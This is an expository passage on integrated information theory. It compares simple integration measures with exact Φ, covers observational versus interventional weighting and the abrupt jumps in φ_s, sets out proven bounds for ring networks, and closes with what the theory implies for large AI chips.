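| Mutual information | no | 0.306 |

Nilsen and colleagues produced the recordings by setting each network to every possible state in turn and letting it run. A network with no noise soon settles into a fixed state or a short cycle, so a recording made without these resets would miss most of what the network can do.

Signal complexity matters here because the perturbational complexity index is also calculated by compressing a recording. Barrett and colleagues cite the study by Nilsen and colleagues as a proof of principle linking the index to an earlier version of Φ. A correlation of 0.722 in noiseless networks of at most six units is modest support for a measure that doctors use on whole brains.

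Agreement was much worse for individual states. The correlation of IIT 2.0 with exact Φ fell from 0.838 for peak values to 0.622 state by state. IIT 2.5 is closer in form to the later versions, but its correlation fell further, from 0.832 to 0.473. The measures calculated from recordings don't assign values to single states at all. This is a serious limitation for research on sleep and anesthesia, where the brain's wiring stays mostly the same while its state changes, because a measure that compares networks well can still follow one network poorly over time.

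### Why low values are easier to predict

For most of the measures, a low score went with a low peak Φ, but a high score could go with almost any peak Φ. This is probably because a network must meet several conditions to have high Φ. It must have many distinguishable states, every one-way cut must affect it, and many of its subsets must have irreducible causes and effects. A simple measure reflects only one or two of these conditions. Failing one is often enough to keep Φ low, but meeting it doesn't ensure that the others hold.

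For example, a one-way ring of six copiers can reach all 64 of its states, so it gets the highest score on state differentiation, but its Φ under IIT 3.0 is just 1.

Measures disagree partly because they use different types of cut. Nilsen and colleagues point out that measures without one-way cuts, such as IIT 2.0 and Φ*, make feed-forward networks and rings seem more integrated than they are under IIT 3.0. They found a cluster of networks with high Φ* and low peak Φ, but removing the most extreme cases hardly changed the overall correlation.

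Networks with a peak Φ of exactly 0 or 1 made up a large part of the sample. A value of 0 means the network is reducible, and a value of 1 usually means its complex is a simple one-way loop. When Nilsen and colleagues removed both kinds, the correlations fell to 0.703 for state differentiation, 0.698 for Φ* and 0.616 for signal complexity. Some of the original agreement therefore came from telling reducible networks and simple loops apart rather than from ranking the more complicated networks, which resemble a brain.

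Pooling networks of different sizes may also have raised the correlations. Average Φ rose from 0.015 for three units to 0.386 for six, while the maximum number of reachable states rose from eight to 64. Even a measure that only counted units would have correlated somewhat with Φ, though it would be useless for comparing two states of the same brain.

### Comparisons with IIT 4.0

Few studies have repeated these tests with the current version of the theory. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (Langer, van Oostrum and Ay, 2024) describes simulated robots trained to steer around a track without touching the walls. Each robot had an internal model of its surroundings made of two, three or four on-off units, with 1,000 robots for each model size. Langer and colleagues calculated Φ under IIT 3.0, both φ_s and Φ under IIT 4.0, and a simpler measure of how much each unit's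 next state depends on the other units.

The values had very different scales. Φ under IIT 3.0 and φ_s both correlated with Φ under IIT 4.0, while the simpler measure correlated with it more weakly. Langer and colleagues find even a weak correlation surprising, given how much the formulas differ, and see it as a sign that the axioms and the mathematics are consistent. The evidence for this is limited, because all four measures are zero when the units don't influence one another, so they could correlate to some extent even if they disagreed about every integrated system.

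Griffith found that, among networks of two gates, IIT 4.0 ranks the mutual copiers above both an AND-OR pair and an AND-XOR pair. Griffith's measures of synergy rank the copiers below both, which Griffith considers more intuitive because the other pairs combine their inputs, while the copiers only pass a state along. A defender of IIT can answer that φ_s was never meant to measure complexity. But the conflict means that a synergy measure can't replace φ_s, even in systems this small.

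The two quantities within IIT 4.0, φ_s and Φ, can also rank systems in opposite orders. The ring of six exact copiers has a higher φ_s than the five-unit network from Albantakis and colleagues, but a lower Φ. Anyone who tests a practical measure against IIT 4.0 therefore has to choose which quantity the measure should track.

φ_s is a particularly hard target because it can jump. *The price of knowing how a network computes* explains that when a small change makes a different cut the weakest per connection, and that cut severs a different number of connections, the reported loss changes abruptly. A search around 400 random networks found 849 such jumps, 99% of which changed φ_s by 25% to 100%. In one network, an arbitrarily small drop in the reliability of one unit takes φ_s from 1.13 to 0.33, while the full structure of causes and effects changes by only 0.02%. A measure that varies smoothly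 can't follow a jump like this, so near one it will put some networks in the wrong order however well it does elsewhere.

### From six units to billions

Nilsen and colleagues treat agreement in small networks as a minimum requirement. There is little reason to expect a measure to work in a brain if it fails in a network of six units, and it may still fail in larger networks even if it passes that test.

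One reason is that the share of networks with a peak Φ of zero fell as the networks grew, and the zero-Φ networks had raised the correlations. If the trend continues, the lower figures of around 0.6 to 0.7 may be a better guide to larger networks than the original figures. The kind of network also matters. Earlier work with more general logic gates found lower correlations for state differentiation and signal complexity, which Nilsen and colleagues think is probably because the gates differed. Neurons are noisy and have many more than two states, so they differ more from the tested units than one type of gate does from another.

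Φ also depends on the causes and effects of subsets of units, whereas all the simpler measures in the study treat the network as a whole. The part of the structure that these measures ignore therefore grows exponentially with the number of units.

With 30 units, the ring of copiers has more than a billion reachable states, but its Φ under IIT 3.0 is still 1. The three-unit network of OR, AND and XOR gates has only six reachable states, and its Φ is 1.92 when only the OR gate is on. State differentiation is therefore more than 100 million times higher for the ring, even though the ring has the lower Φ.

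The measures might also agree more on larger networks, which may be less sensitive to the details of a single connection. Testing this would require exact values for large and varied networks, which exhaustive calculation can't produce. The larger networks with proven values, such as rings, are much more regular than a brain.

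## Whether observation or intervention can fix the value

A recording shows what a system does when left to run, whereas exact Φ depends on how the system would respond in every state it could be in. An observational measure and an interventional measure can therefore disagree even when they use the same formula and the same transition probabilities. The probability that a system is in state *x* and then moves to state *y* is

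P(*x*, then *y*) = P(*y* | *x*) × P(*x*)

An observational measure sets P(*x*) to the share of time the system spends in state *x*. An interventional measure gives every state the same probability, as if an experimenter had put the system into a random state.

Suppose the mutual copiers are both off. Each unit keeps copying a 0 from the other, so the pair stays in state 00. A recording of the pair contains no variation, so every observational measure gives 0. Five of the six measures that Mediano and colleagues compare cannot exceed the information the whole system carries over time, which is zero here. The sixth, stochastic interaction, is the difference between two uncertainties that are both zero. With equal weights, the 2008 formula still gives 2 bits, because it also counts what the units would do in the other three states.

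If the pair starts in 10 instead, it alternates between 10 and 01. The whole pair then carries 1 bit about its past, but so does each unit alone, because each unit always switches. Whole-minus-sum, one of the two observational measures derived from the 2008 formula, gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. The same wiring can therefore give 0 or −1 bit, depending only on how the units start.

Noise can make the two kinds of measure agree. If each copier makes a mistake 1% of the time, the pair eventually spends equal time in all four states, and whole-minus-sum gives 1.84 bits with either set of weights. But the recording has to be long enough, because a pair that starts in 00 has a 67% chance of staying there for 20 steps.

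Equal weights are part of a definition and don't require an intervention, which is a way of collecting data. A researcher could fill in the transition probability matrix from a passive recording in which every state occurs often enough, and apply equal weights afterwards. But such a recording can mislead if something outside the system influences it. For example, if a third neuron drives A and, one step later, B, then A's state predicts B's next state even though setting A by hand would not affect B.

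### Whether states that never occur should count

Proponents of IIT want a measure of what a system could do. According to *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, a system has causal power of its own if it provides a repertoire of potential states and specifies one of them. On this view, a copier that is off still has a cause and an effect, because its neighbor would have been on if the copier were on.

Two AND gates that each read both units also stay in 00 once there. When both are off, three of the four previous states are possible, so the pair carries 2 − log₂ 3 = 0.415 bits about its past. Each gate alone carries 0.082 bits, which leaves 0.25 bits of integrated information under the 2008 formula. Left alone in 00, the gates and the copiers behave identically forever, yet the gates have 0.25 bits and the copiers have 2. A proponent can say this difference is correct, because switching on one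 unit would have different effects in the two systems.

A critic can object that the difference comes entirely from states that never occur. In larger systems, nearly all states never occur. A system of a hundred on-off units that changed state a thousand times a second would need about 4 × 10^19 years to visit every state once. Tegmark raises a version of the same objection when he complains that weighting all states equally makes neurons fire half the time.

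Some properties concern things that never happen. A bridge has a load limit even if no truck that heavy ever crosses it, though engineers don't rate the bridge by averaging over every conceivable load. Similarly, there is good reason to care about states a system never visits, but it doesn't follow that each should count as much as the states the system is usually in.

The best argument for equal weights comes from Barrett and Mediano, two critics of IIT, who argue that any other weighting would depend on arbitrary information held by an observer. They also reject observed frequencies, because a system's behavior could change after the recording stops, so nobody could know whether the recording had captured everything the system can do. This is a problem for a quantity that is supposed to belong to the system itself. But equal weights also involve an arbitrary choice, since they depend on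 how one divides the system into states.

The choice therefore depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether a brain's activity becomes less integrated during sleep can reasonably use the activity that occurs, but measuring Φ requires the responses to states that didn't occur.

Some experiments fall between observation and intervention. Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, grew neurons on a chip and sent pulses to them through 32 electrodes. They estimated transition probabilities only from the trials with pulses, citing the preference in IIT for perturbation. Their proxy for integrated information, based on synergy between pairs of recording sites, rose over the early sessions and then fell or leveled off. But 32 electrodes allow about 4.3 billion pulse patterns, and each session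 had only 256 trials, with some patterns more likely than others. A pulse also adds to whatever the neurons were already doing, so it doesn't set the whole culture to a chosen state. Mayama and colleagues accordingly limit their claims to the proxy.

### What input and output can show

A researcher who accepts equal weights still has to learn the transition probabilities. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, Diaoxuan He, Linqian Wu and colleagues examine when an experiment can establish φ_s. They use networks of four and five on-off units, for which they can calculate φ_s exactly.

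Their method, which they also apply to circuits in language models, considers claims such as "φ_s is above 0.5". An experimenter may set units, let the network run and record the result as often as necessary, but must have at most a 5% chance of asserting a false claim. The number of trials depends on the most similar network for which the claim is false. Let D* be the average evidence per trial against that network, under the best choice of experiments. If the two networks produce identical data, D* is zero and no number of trials is enough. Otherwise the experimenter needs at least

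ln(1/0.05) / D* ≈ 3 / D*

trials on average.

The study uses a revised φ_s, with an upper limit introduced in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*. Under this revision, a system must also have alternative states available, so φ_s can't exceed −log₂ of the probability of its selected cause or effect state. As Tanabe notes, the revised φ_s can be zero in a deterministic system. The exact mutual copiers have 2 ibits in the 2023 paper but 0 under the revision, because their next state is certain.

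Most of the examples use parity units, which turn on when an odd number of their inputs were on. Each does this correctly with a fixed probability, called its reliability. In one network, each of four parity units takes input from the other three, and their reliabilities are 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The network's φ_s is 0.28 ibits in every state. He, Wu and colleagues compare it with a feed-forward chain that has a φ_s of zero. The chain's first unit turns on with probability 0.5, and each later unit copies the one before it with a reliability of 0.697.

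The experimenter sets unit 1 and, two steps later, reads the output from unit 1 of the recurrent network or unit 3 of the chain. In both systems the output matches the input 57.8% of the time, whatever states the other units started in.

The reason is that even numbers of contributions cancel in a parity calculation. In the recurrent network, the input reaches the output through three intermediate units, while each of the other starting states reaches it through two and cancels. The output is therefore the input, possibly reversed by errors in four updates. A unit with reliability *p* preserves a fraction 2*p* − 1 of the signal:

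0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155

The two links in the chain each preserve 0.394, and 0.394² is also 0.155, so both systems match the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2 = 0.578.

No number of such trials can show which system is in the box. But the outputs match only at this delay and differ after one or three steps. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four trials, even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time.

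The example is a special case of a general result. For any recurrent network of *n* units and any delay of T steps, there is a feed-forward network of *n*(T + 1) units with the same input-output behavior at that delay and a φ_s of zero. Critics of IIT use such pairs in the "unfolding argument" against theories that tie consciousness to causal structure. He, Wu and colleagues conclude that behavior alone can't distinguish two implementations, but that other experiments can. This answers the objection that φ_s can't be measured. It doesn't answer the harder part of the critics' challenge, which is to give a reason to think that the recurrent network is conscious and the feed-forward one isn't.

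### When one unit goes unrecorded

Measurements inside the network can fail to fix φ_s if even one unit goes unrecorded. Suppose the experimenter sets all four parity units, lets the network run for one step and records only units 1 to 3. Unit 4's reliability affects only its own next state, so the recorded data don't depend on it. If the three recorded units each have a reliability of 0.822, values of φ_s from 0 to 1.13 ibits fit the same recording.

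The top value requires all four reliabilities to be exactly equal. Otherwise the maximum is 1.04 ibits, which is most of the 1.21 that any four-unit system can have. If the range includes the top value, a valid 95% interval for φ_s must be at least 1.02 ibits wide on average, however many trials are run. The data can't distinguish the two ends of the range, so the interval has to contain both at least 90% of the time. Other reliabilities gave a smaller minimum width, but never less than about 0.30 ibits.

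Waiting another step helps because unit 4's errors then reach the recorded units. In a simulated test, unit 4 had a reliability of 0.85 in one condition and 0.55 in the other, which changes φ_s by 0.24 ibits. In 256 attempts, recording the other three units after one step never showed which condition had the higher φ_s. Recording them after two steps showed it every time with the largest budget. Recording all four units after one step also showed it every time, with a quarter of that budget.

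With two hidden units, even longer recordings can fail to fix the value of φ_s. In a five-unit parity network that starts from a known state, the recorded units depend on the two hidden ones only through the product of the fractions of signal they preserve. Hidden units with reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.90 preserve fractions of 0.40 and 0.80, whose product is 0.32. Reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.82 give fractions of 0.50 and 0.64, whose product is also 0.32. The two networks therefore have the same probabilities for every recording of any length, although they can have different values of φ_s. If one hidden unit is set once, one step into the run, the probabilities of the recorded outcomes differ between the networks by up to 1.8 percentage points, so enough trials will distinguish them.

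Here intervention does something that passive recording of the same units can't. The experimenter doesn't have to put the network into every possible state, but does have to know that the hidden units exist and be able to reach one of them. These requirements are hard to meet in a brain, where most neurons go unrecorded.

### Why φ_s can jump

Complete access doesn't remove every difficulty, because φ_s still jumps when a different cut becomes the weakest per connection.

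He, Wu and colleagues give an example with four parity units in which two cuts tie at a loss of 0.089 ibits per severed connection. One severs three connections into unit 3 and loses 0.267 ibits in total, and the other severs ten connections and loses 0.889. If unit 3 is very slightly less reliable, the definition selects the small cut and φ_s is about 0.27, but if unit 3 is very slightly more reliable, the definition selects the large cut and φ_s is about 0.89. When the selection switches between two cuts in this way, the ratio of the higher φ_s to the lower equals the ratio of the numbers of connections severed, here 10 to 3, unless the new upper limit applies.

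This jump doesn't depend on an exact tie or on symmetry. The four units have clearly different reliabilities, and He, Wu and colleagues prove that the two levels persist even when all 64 transition probabilities vary independently by small amounts.

He, Wu and colleagues found the 849 jumps mentioned earlier by searching 400 random four-unit networks, 317 of which had at least one state with a positive φ_s. From each such state, they gradually changed all the connection strengths and biases in two random directions. Between a quarter and a half of the paths crossed a jump within a distance of one, equivalent to changing each of the 20 parameters by about 0.22. These changes were modest, since the connection strengths in half of the networks averaged a little under 1. Five-unit networks gave similar results.

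Of the 849 jumps, 720 came from a switch between cuts. These jumps disappear if the search selects the cut with the smallest total loss, without dividing by the number of connections, and reports that loss, because two cuts have equal losses at the point where one replaces the other as the minimum. The division is one of the steps that the uniqueness theorem doesn't cover, so most of the jumps come from a choice that the axioms don't clearly require. Without the division, however, the search would again tend to select cuts that split off single units.

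The other 129 jumps came from a change in the selected cause or effect state, and all but one took φ_s to or from zero. They are fewer but matter more to the theory, because a system with a φ_s of zero can't be a complex.

### What it costs to establish a claim

Near a jump, a claim can be true by a wide margin and still be very hard to establish. In the example with unit 3, φ_s exceeds 0.5 by about 0.39 ibits just above the jump. But to rule out the low value, the experimenter has to show that unit 3's reliability is above 0.758. Each time the gap between the reliability and 0.758 halves, the number of trials needed quadruples.

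| Unit 3's reliability above the jump, percentage points | Margin of the claim, ibits | Minimum trials on average | Median trials in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.43 | 2,980 | 24,000 |
| 0.53 | 0.40 | 49,800 | 500,000 |
| 0.13 | 0.39 | 804,000 | 9.4 million |
| 0.03 | 0.39 | 12.9 million | 176 million |

Most networks aren't this close to a jump. Among 6,000 random versions of the network, φ_s was above 0.5 in 5,241, always by more than 0.12 ibits. Establishing that it was above 0.5 took at least 880 times as much effort for the hardest 1% of those 5,241 networks as for the median one. A researcher who doesn't know where the jumps are can't tell in advance whether a network is close to one.

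Calculating φ_s from a model fitted to the data has the same weakness. With 262,144 recorded transitions, the fitted networks predicted the real ones almost perfectly, but about 1% of them gave a φ_s wrong by more than 20%. With 1,024 transitions, the share was 16% in networks with excitatory connections between units and 54% in networks with mixed connections. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the model has the right φ_s.

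One-sided claims about φ_s, such as lower bounds, are more robust than estimates of its value. When all four units have a reliability of exactly 0.822, cutting off one unit's inputs severs three connections and loses 0.33 ibits, while cutting off all four units' inputs severs twelve and loses 1.31. The loss per connection is the same, so the two cuts tie. The rule for ties takes the larger loss, which the new upper limit lowers to 1.13. If one unit is even slightly less reliable than the rest, φ_s drops to 0.33. At the tie, estimates from 65,536 transitions were wrong by 0.80 ibits on average. But a method that computes only a lower bound established that φ_s was above 0.31 in all 256 simulated datasets, on both sides of the jump.

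The bound can't rise much further, because no amount of data can reliably establish a value above 0.33 at the tie unless the experimenter already knows that the reliabilities are equal, even though the true value is 1.13.

Prior knowledge also reduces the number of transitions needed to establish a lower bound. For a different parity network, establishing that φ_s was above 1.004 took 7.5 million transitions when all 64 transition probabilities were unknown. It took 260,000 when the experimenter knew the wiring, and 53,000 when the experimenter also tested the claim directly instead of first estimating every reliability.

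The jumps may also matter less for consciousness than they seem to. He, Wu and colleagues describe φ_s as the quantity that IIT identifies with consciousness, but in IIT 4.0 that quantity is Φ, which comes from the full structure of causes and effects. In the network with the tie, the full structure changed by only 0.02% when φ_s dropped, and the selected system still consisted of the same units. According to the theory, the network's experience would have stayed almost the same.

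This reassurance holds only if no other candidate is close. If an overlapping set of units had a φ_s of 0.5, a fall from 1.13 to 0.33 would make the overlapping set the better candidate, and the theory would assign consciousness to different units. To establish which set is the complex, an experimenter has to show that one set's lower bound is higher than every rival's upper bound. Near a jump, the range between a set's bounds has to include both the high value and the low one, so the ranges for rival sets can overlap however much data the experimenter collects.

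## What can be proved without exhaustive calculation

Some facts about φ_s and Φ follow from a network's wiring, so a proof can establish them without measurements or a search through every cut. A proof can also cover networks of every size, whereas PyPhi is limited to about a dozen units.

### Networks with zero integration

The easiest thing to prove is that a system isn't integrated. No cut has a loss below zero, so finding one cut that changes nothing is enough to prove it. Tononi used this reasoning in 2004 for systems whose parts don't interact. For these systems, it works with any distance measure, because cutting between the parts leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

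A purely feed-forward network also has a cut of this kind. Albantakis and colleagues state the general rule that φ_s is zero unless the system is strongly connected, meaning that a path of connections leads from every unit to every other. To see why, suppose no path leads from unit X to unit Y. Take the set containing X and all the units it can reach. No connection leads out of this set, so cutting its outputs has no effect.

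The rule holds in every state and at every level of noise. A computer can check it even for a system with millions of units, because the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the wiring diagram.

A system with zero integrated information can still have parts that are integrated. Tanabe describes three units, two that copy each other and a third that copies itself, each correctly 75% of the time. The three together have a φ_s of zero, but the pair has a φ_s of 0.66 ibits. A purely feed-forward network can't contain a complex, because every subset of it is also feed-forward, and a single unit that doesn't affect itself has no integration.

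Strong connectivity doesn't guarantee a positive φ_s. The AND and OR gates described earlier affect each other, yet their φ_s is zero when both are off. The revised φ_s in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* is zero for every deterministic network, however strongly connected it is. In such a network the selected effect state is certain, which makes the upper limit added by the revision zero. The same is true of every subset, since IIT holds the units outside the subset at their current states. But this result applies to one grain at a time, because larger units built from deterministic ones can have uncertain next states when several detailed states count as the same state of the larger unit.

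### Upper bounds

For strongly connected networks, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, proved upper bounds for IIT 4.0 that depend only on the number of units. The proofs assume discrete time steps and units that don't influence one another within a step. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi work with on-off units but say the results extend to units with more states.

The main step is short. Suppose a unit will be in a certain state with probability *p*, and a cut replaces one of its inputs with noise. The new probability is the average of two values, one for each state of that input. One of the two is *p* and the other can't be negative, so the average is at least *p*/2. Each severed connection therefore halves the probability at worst, which costs at most log₂ 2 = 1 ibit. It follows that a cut can't lose more ibits than the number of connections it severs. The other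 ceilings come from counting connections and subsets:

| Quantity | Ceiling for *n* units | Six units |
|---|---|---|
| φ_s | *n*(*n* − 1) | 30 |
| φ_d of one distinction | *n*² | 36 |
| All distinctions together | *n*² × 2^n / 2 | 1,152 |
| All relations together | *n*² × 2^(2^n − 1) | about 3 × 10^20 |

Real networks can be very far below these figures. The richly connected six-unit lattice from the IIT 4.0 paper has a Φ of 11,452.

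Zaeemzadeh and Tononi prove that no system of two or more units can have all its distinctions at their maximum. For example, an AND gate with three inputs can respond as strongly as possible to the full set only because it responds weakly to smaller sets. When all three inputs are on, the gate is certain to turn on, compared with a probability of 1/8 by chance, so severing all three connections loses 3 ibits, the most possible. Any two of those inputs alone give the gate only a 1/2 probability of turning on, so severing those two connections loses ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ⅛) = 1 ibit, out of a maximum of 2.

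Zaeemzadeh and Tononi also found that the relations add up to the highest total when distinctions with equally large purviews have equal values of φ_d. Random wiring doesn't produce such regularity, so they expect the highest values of Φ in dense, grid-like networks, which they think exist toward the back of the human cortex. This is still a conjecture about which networks come close to the upper bound. A random network could fall far short of that bound and still have an enormous Φ.

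These ceilings can show that a small complex has a small Φ, which is partly why Zaeemzadeh and Tononi assign trivial values to computers. They can't show that any system has a large Φ, because 20 unconnected units have the same ceiling as an integrated network of 20 units.

### A ring with a provably large Φ

Mayeux used the 2023 version of IIT 4.0 to prove a lower bound for one family of networks, in which *N* on-off units form a ring. Each unit's next state is the exclusive-or of its own state and the states of the next two units clockwise, so it will be on if an odd number of the three are on now. If all the units are on, each has three active inputs, so the whole ring stays on.

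*N* has to be at least 8 and can't be a multiple of 3. The second condition ensures that every state has exactly one predecessor. This fails in a ring of nine, where the pattern on-on-off, repeated three times, gives every unit exactly two active inputs, so the whole ring turns off. A ring that is already off stays off, so the all-off state has more than one predecessor.

To prove that the ring is a complex, Mayeux had to compare its φ_s with that of every subset. Exclusive-or units make the loss from a cut easy to count. If a cut makes any input random, the unit is equally likely to be on or off next, whatever its other inputs are, so the probability of its correct next state falls from 1 to 1/2. Severing more of its inputs doesn't lower that probability further. Mayeux calls a unit damaged if the cut severs at least one of its inputs. A cut that damages *d* units lowers the probability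 of the ring's next state from 1 to 2^−d, so the loss is *d* ibits. The loss on the cause side is the same, because each state has only one predecessor.

The weakest cut is the one with the fewest damaged units per severed connection. IIT 4.0 counts every connection that could run across the cut, including those the ring lacks. Mayeux proves limits on how many connections a cut can sever if it damages only one, two or three units. A cut into three arcs, which damages four units, severs enough connections to have a lower ratio than any of them. For a ring of eight, the arcs have two, three and three units:

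| Units damaged | Connections severed | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.143 |
| 2 | at most 16 | at least 0.125 |
| 3 | at most 26 | at least 0.115 |
| 4, by the cut into three arcs | 36 | 0.111 |

The weakest cut must therefore damage at least four units, so φ_s is at least 4. Mayeux's theorem is printed with "more than 4", but the proof shows only "at least 4". The last step of the proof uses IIT 4.0's convention for tied partitions.

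The same reasoning shows that φ_s stays below 8 however long the ring is. The cut into three arcs always severs more than *N*²/2 connections, so the lowest loss per connection is below 8/*N*², and no cut severs more than *N*(*N* − 1) connections.

Any proper subset lacks at least one unit, and the gap makes the subset easier to cut. Take half of the subset's units, going counterclockwise from a gap, and sever their inputs from the other half. Each unit's inputs lie clockwise of it, so only the unit right before the gap can lose one. The cut therefore loses at most 1 ibit. For a subset of *k* units, it severs at least (*k*² − 1)/4 connections, and no cut severs more than *k*(*k* − 1). This gives

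φ_s ≤ *k*(*k* − 1) × 4/(*k*² − 1) = 4*k*/(*k* + 1)

which is always below 4. For seven units of a ring of eight, for example, the limit is 3.5. The whole ring therefore has a higher φ_s than any of its subsets, and Mayeux proves this for every state.

The lower bound on Φ applies only when all the units are on. It comes from arcs, which are runs of consecutive units. Mayeux proves that every arc of three or more units is a distinction. For example, an arc of five units contains all the inputs of three units, so it fully determines what those three do next. Any split of the arc removes an input from at least one of the three, which is then equally likely to be on or off next, so the effect is irreducible. A similar argument shows that the arc has an irreducible cause, which includes every unit of the arc having been on.

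Many of these arcs overlap. In a ring of 20, choose one unit and consider the arcs that start one to nine units before it and end one to nine units after it. There are 9 × 9 = 81 of them. All 81 specify that the chosen unit is on, so any two or more of them form a relation, which makes 2^81 − 82 relations, or about 2.4 × 10^24. Mayeux shows that each is worth at least 2^−N/(2*N*) ibits and arrives at the general bound

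Φ ≥ 2^⌊*N*²/8⌋ × 2^−N/(2*N*) − 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. The bound exceeds 2.6 × 10^7 for 20 units and is about 1.8 × 10^46 for 40. It is deliberately crude. For 20 units, the exponent *N*²/8 counts only 50 of the 81 arcs, and using all of them would give about 5.8 × 10^16. For 11 units or fewer, the formula gives a negative number, so the bound is informative only from 13 units on, just beyond PyPhi's usual range.

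Nearly all of this Φ comes from relations. Mayeux calculated every distinction for rings of 8, 10, 11 and 13 units and found only arcs and the whole ring. If the pattern continues, a ring of 20 has 341 of more than a million possible distinctions. With the φ_d values Mayeux reports, these add up to 189 ibits. Without relations, Φ would grow only as roughly *N*²/2. The astronomical figures therefore depend on the decision to add relations to Φ at full weight.

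### The computer check

Mayeux wrote the definitions in the proof assistant Lean and fixed the statements to be proved, and language models then wrote the formal proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so the use of language models doesn't weaken the result. The definitions take about 7,300 lines and the proofs about 9,200. Most of the proof lines are for the claim that the ring is a complex. The Lean proofs don't cover the claim that only arcs are distinctions, but neither theorem needs it.

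Lean can't check whether the definitions it is given match the published theory, and they seem to differ on single units. Mayeux gives a single unit a φ_s of zero, but *System Integrated Information* has an example in which a single unit is a complex with a φ_s of 0.49. The difference doesn't affect the theorem, because a single on-off unit can't have a φ_s above 1 ibit and the ring's φ_s is at least 4.

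The revision of φ_s affects the theorem much more. Mayeux's ring is deterministic, so the revised φ_s is zero for the ring and all its subsets. The ring is therefore a complex according to the 2023 paper but not according to *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, at least at this grain. A little noise would make the ring's φ_s positive again, but the proofs don't cover a noisy ring.

### Why φ_s can stay small while Φ grows

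Tanabe used the revised φ_s to study permutation networks, in which each unit copies one other unit or itself and no two units copy the same unit. All units start in the same state. If the connections form two or more separate loops, the whole network isn't strongly connected, so φ_s is zero. Only one in *n* of the possible wirings of *n* units forms a single loop.

For a single loop, let η be the probability that a unit copies correctly. The selected effect state has all units unchanged, and its probability is η^n. The weakest cut severs two links, which gives

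φ_s = min{2η^n log₂(2η), −*n* log₂ η}

The first term is the loss at the cut, which increases as copying becomes more reliable. The second is the limit that the revision added, which falls to zero as the ring becomes deterministic. φ_s is highest at the reliability where the two are equal:

| Units in the ring | Best reliability, η | Highest φ_s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.772 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.827 | 0.822 |
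| 5 | 0.884 | 0.888 |
| 10 | 0.937 | 0.943 |

As the ring gets longer, the best reliability approaches 1, but η^n approaches 1/2. Both terms then approach 1, so the highest φ_s approaches 1 ibit but never reaches it.

Other networks can exceed 1 ibit, but the revised φ_s grows slowly in all of them. Suppose *n* on-off units have a φ_s of *x*. The selected effect state then has a probability *p* of at most 2^−x, because φ_s can't exceed −log₂ *p*. Its average probability over all 2^n present states is at least *p*/2^n, so its score can't be more than *np*. Since φ_s can't exceed that score either,

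*x* ≤ *n* × 2^−x

This limits φ_s to about 2.8 ibits for 20 units, 7 for 1,000 and 25 for a billion. In the 2023 version, the limit is *n*(*n* − 1), which is 380 for 20 units.

Tanabe doesn't calculate Φ, and low values of φ_s don't limit it in a comparable way. Under the 2023 formulas, one can compare Mayeux's ring with a ring of exact copiers in which every unit is on. The method used earlier for six copiers gives the copying ring a Φ of 1.5 times its number of units.

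| Ring with all units on | φ_s | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 copiers | 2 | 30 |
| 20 exclusive-or units | 4 to 7 | more than 2.6 × 10^7 |
| 40 copiers | 2 | 60 |
| 40 exclusive-or units | 4 to 7 | at least 1.8 × 10^46 |

With 40 units, the exclusive-or ring has at most 3.5 times the φ_s of the copiers but more than 10^44 times their Φ. The two measures therefore give very different answers to how much more conscious one ring is than the other, and IIT officially uses the ratio of Φ. However, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi describe the clinical tests inspired by IIT as crude proxies for φ_s. The success of those tests is some evidence that integration matters for consciousness, but it doesn't support differences in consciousness as large as those in Φ.

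### Which networks remain unsettled

φ_s is provably zero for every network that isn't strongly connected and, under the revision, for every deterministic network at the grain in question. Among noisy, strongly connected networks, Tanabe's formula gives an exact φ_s for copying rings of any length in a uniform state. For Mayeux's exclusive-or rings, the proofs give a minimum for Φ but not its exact value. They also exclude rings whose length is a multiple of 3, and the minimum is proved only for the state with every unit on.

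Brains are noisy, irregular and full of loops, so none of these exact results applies to them. The proofs for rings require every unit to follow the same rule, and they can't simply be extended to rings with small irregularities, because φ_s can jump when a connection changes slightly. *The price of knowing how a network computes* proves limits on φ_s that hold throughout a small region of irregular networks, but only for networks of four units.

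There is also no proof that large dense grids are complexes, although proponents expect dense grids to have the highest Φ. The published values come from small examples such as the six-unit lattice. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi constructed networks in which the total for relations grows faster than exponentially in numerical tests, but they didn't show that these networks are complexes either. It is therefore unknown whether any complex comes near the ceiling. For 20 units, Mayeux's lower bound has eight digits, while the ceiling has more than 315,000.

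## What follows for large AI hardware

IIT assigns Φ to physical devices, not to the programs they run, so an AI model as such has no Φ. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, argue that even a perfect simulation of a brain would have only a simulated Φ. To find the computer's real Φ, a researcher would have to analyze its physical parts, such as transistors, and look for the grain at which Φ is highest.

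The feed-forward structure of a language model therefore doesn't determine the value for the hardware that runs it. To produce a token (a word or part of a word), most language models pass numbers through a series of layers in one direction. A physical network wired that way would have a φ_s of zero. But a processor uses the same circuits for every layer and reads back results it has stored in memory, so the chip contains loops that the model lacks. Conversely, a program that simulates a densely connected network adds no wires to the chip. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) predicts that the physical computer will divide into many parts whatever software it runs. Software can still affect φ_s and Φ, because both depend on the current state of the chip's units, which the software sets.

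### The scale of a real chip

Nvidia says its Blackwell accelerators, the type of chip that trains and runs most large AI models, have 208 billion transistors each. If each transistor is a unit that is either on or off, the chip has 2^208,000,000,000 possible states, a number with about 63 billion digits. Integrated information can be calculated exactly only for systems of up to about 12 units, which have 4,096 states.

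Transistors may be the wrong units, since a common type of memory cell uses six of them to store one bit. But dividing by six leaves about 35 billion units, and the number of states still has more than 10 billion digits. There are about as many candidate systems as states, so no computer could list them. If each added unit multiplies the work by 13, as Hanson and Walker estimated for IIT 3.0, a computer a million times faster could handle only about five more units.

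### The computer with 117 gates

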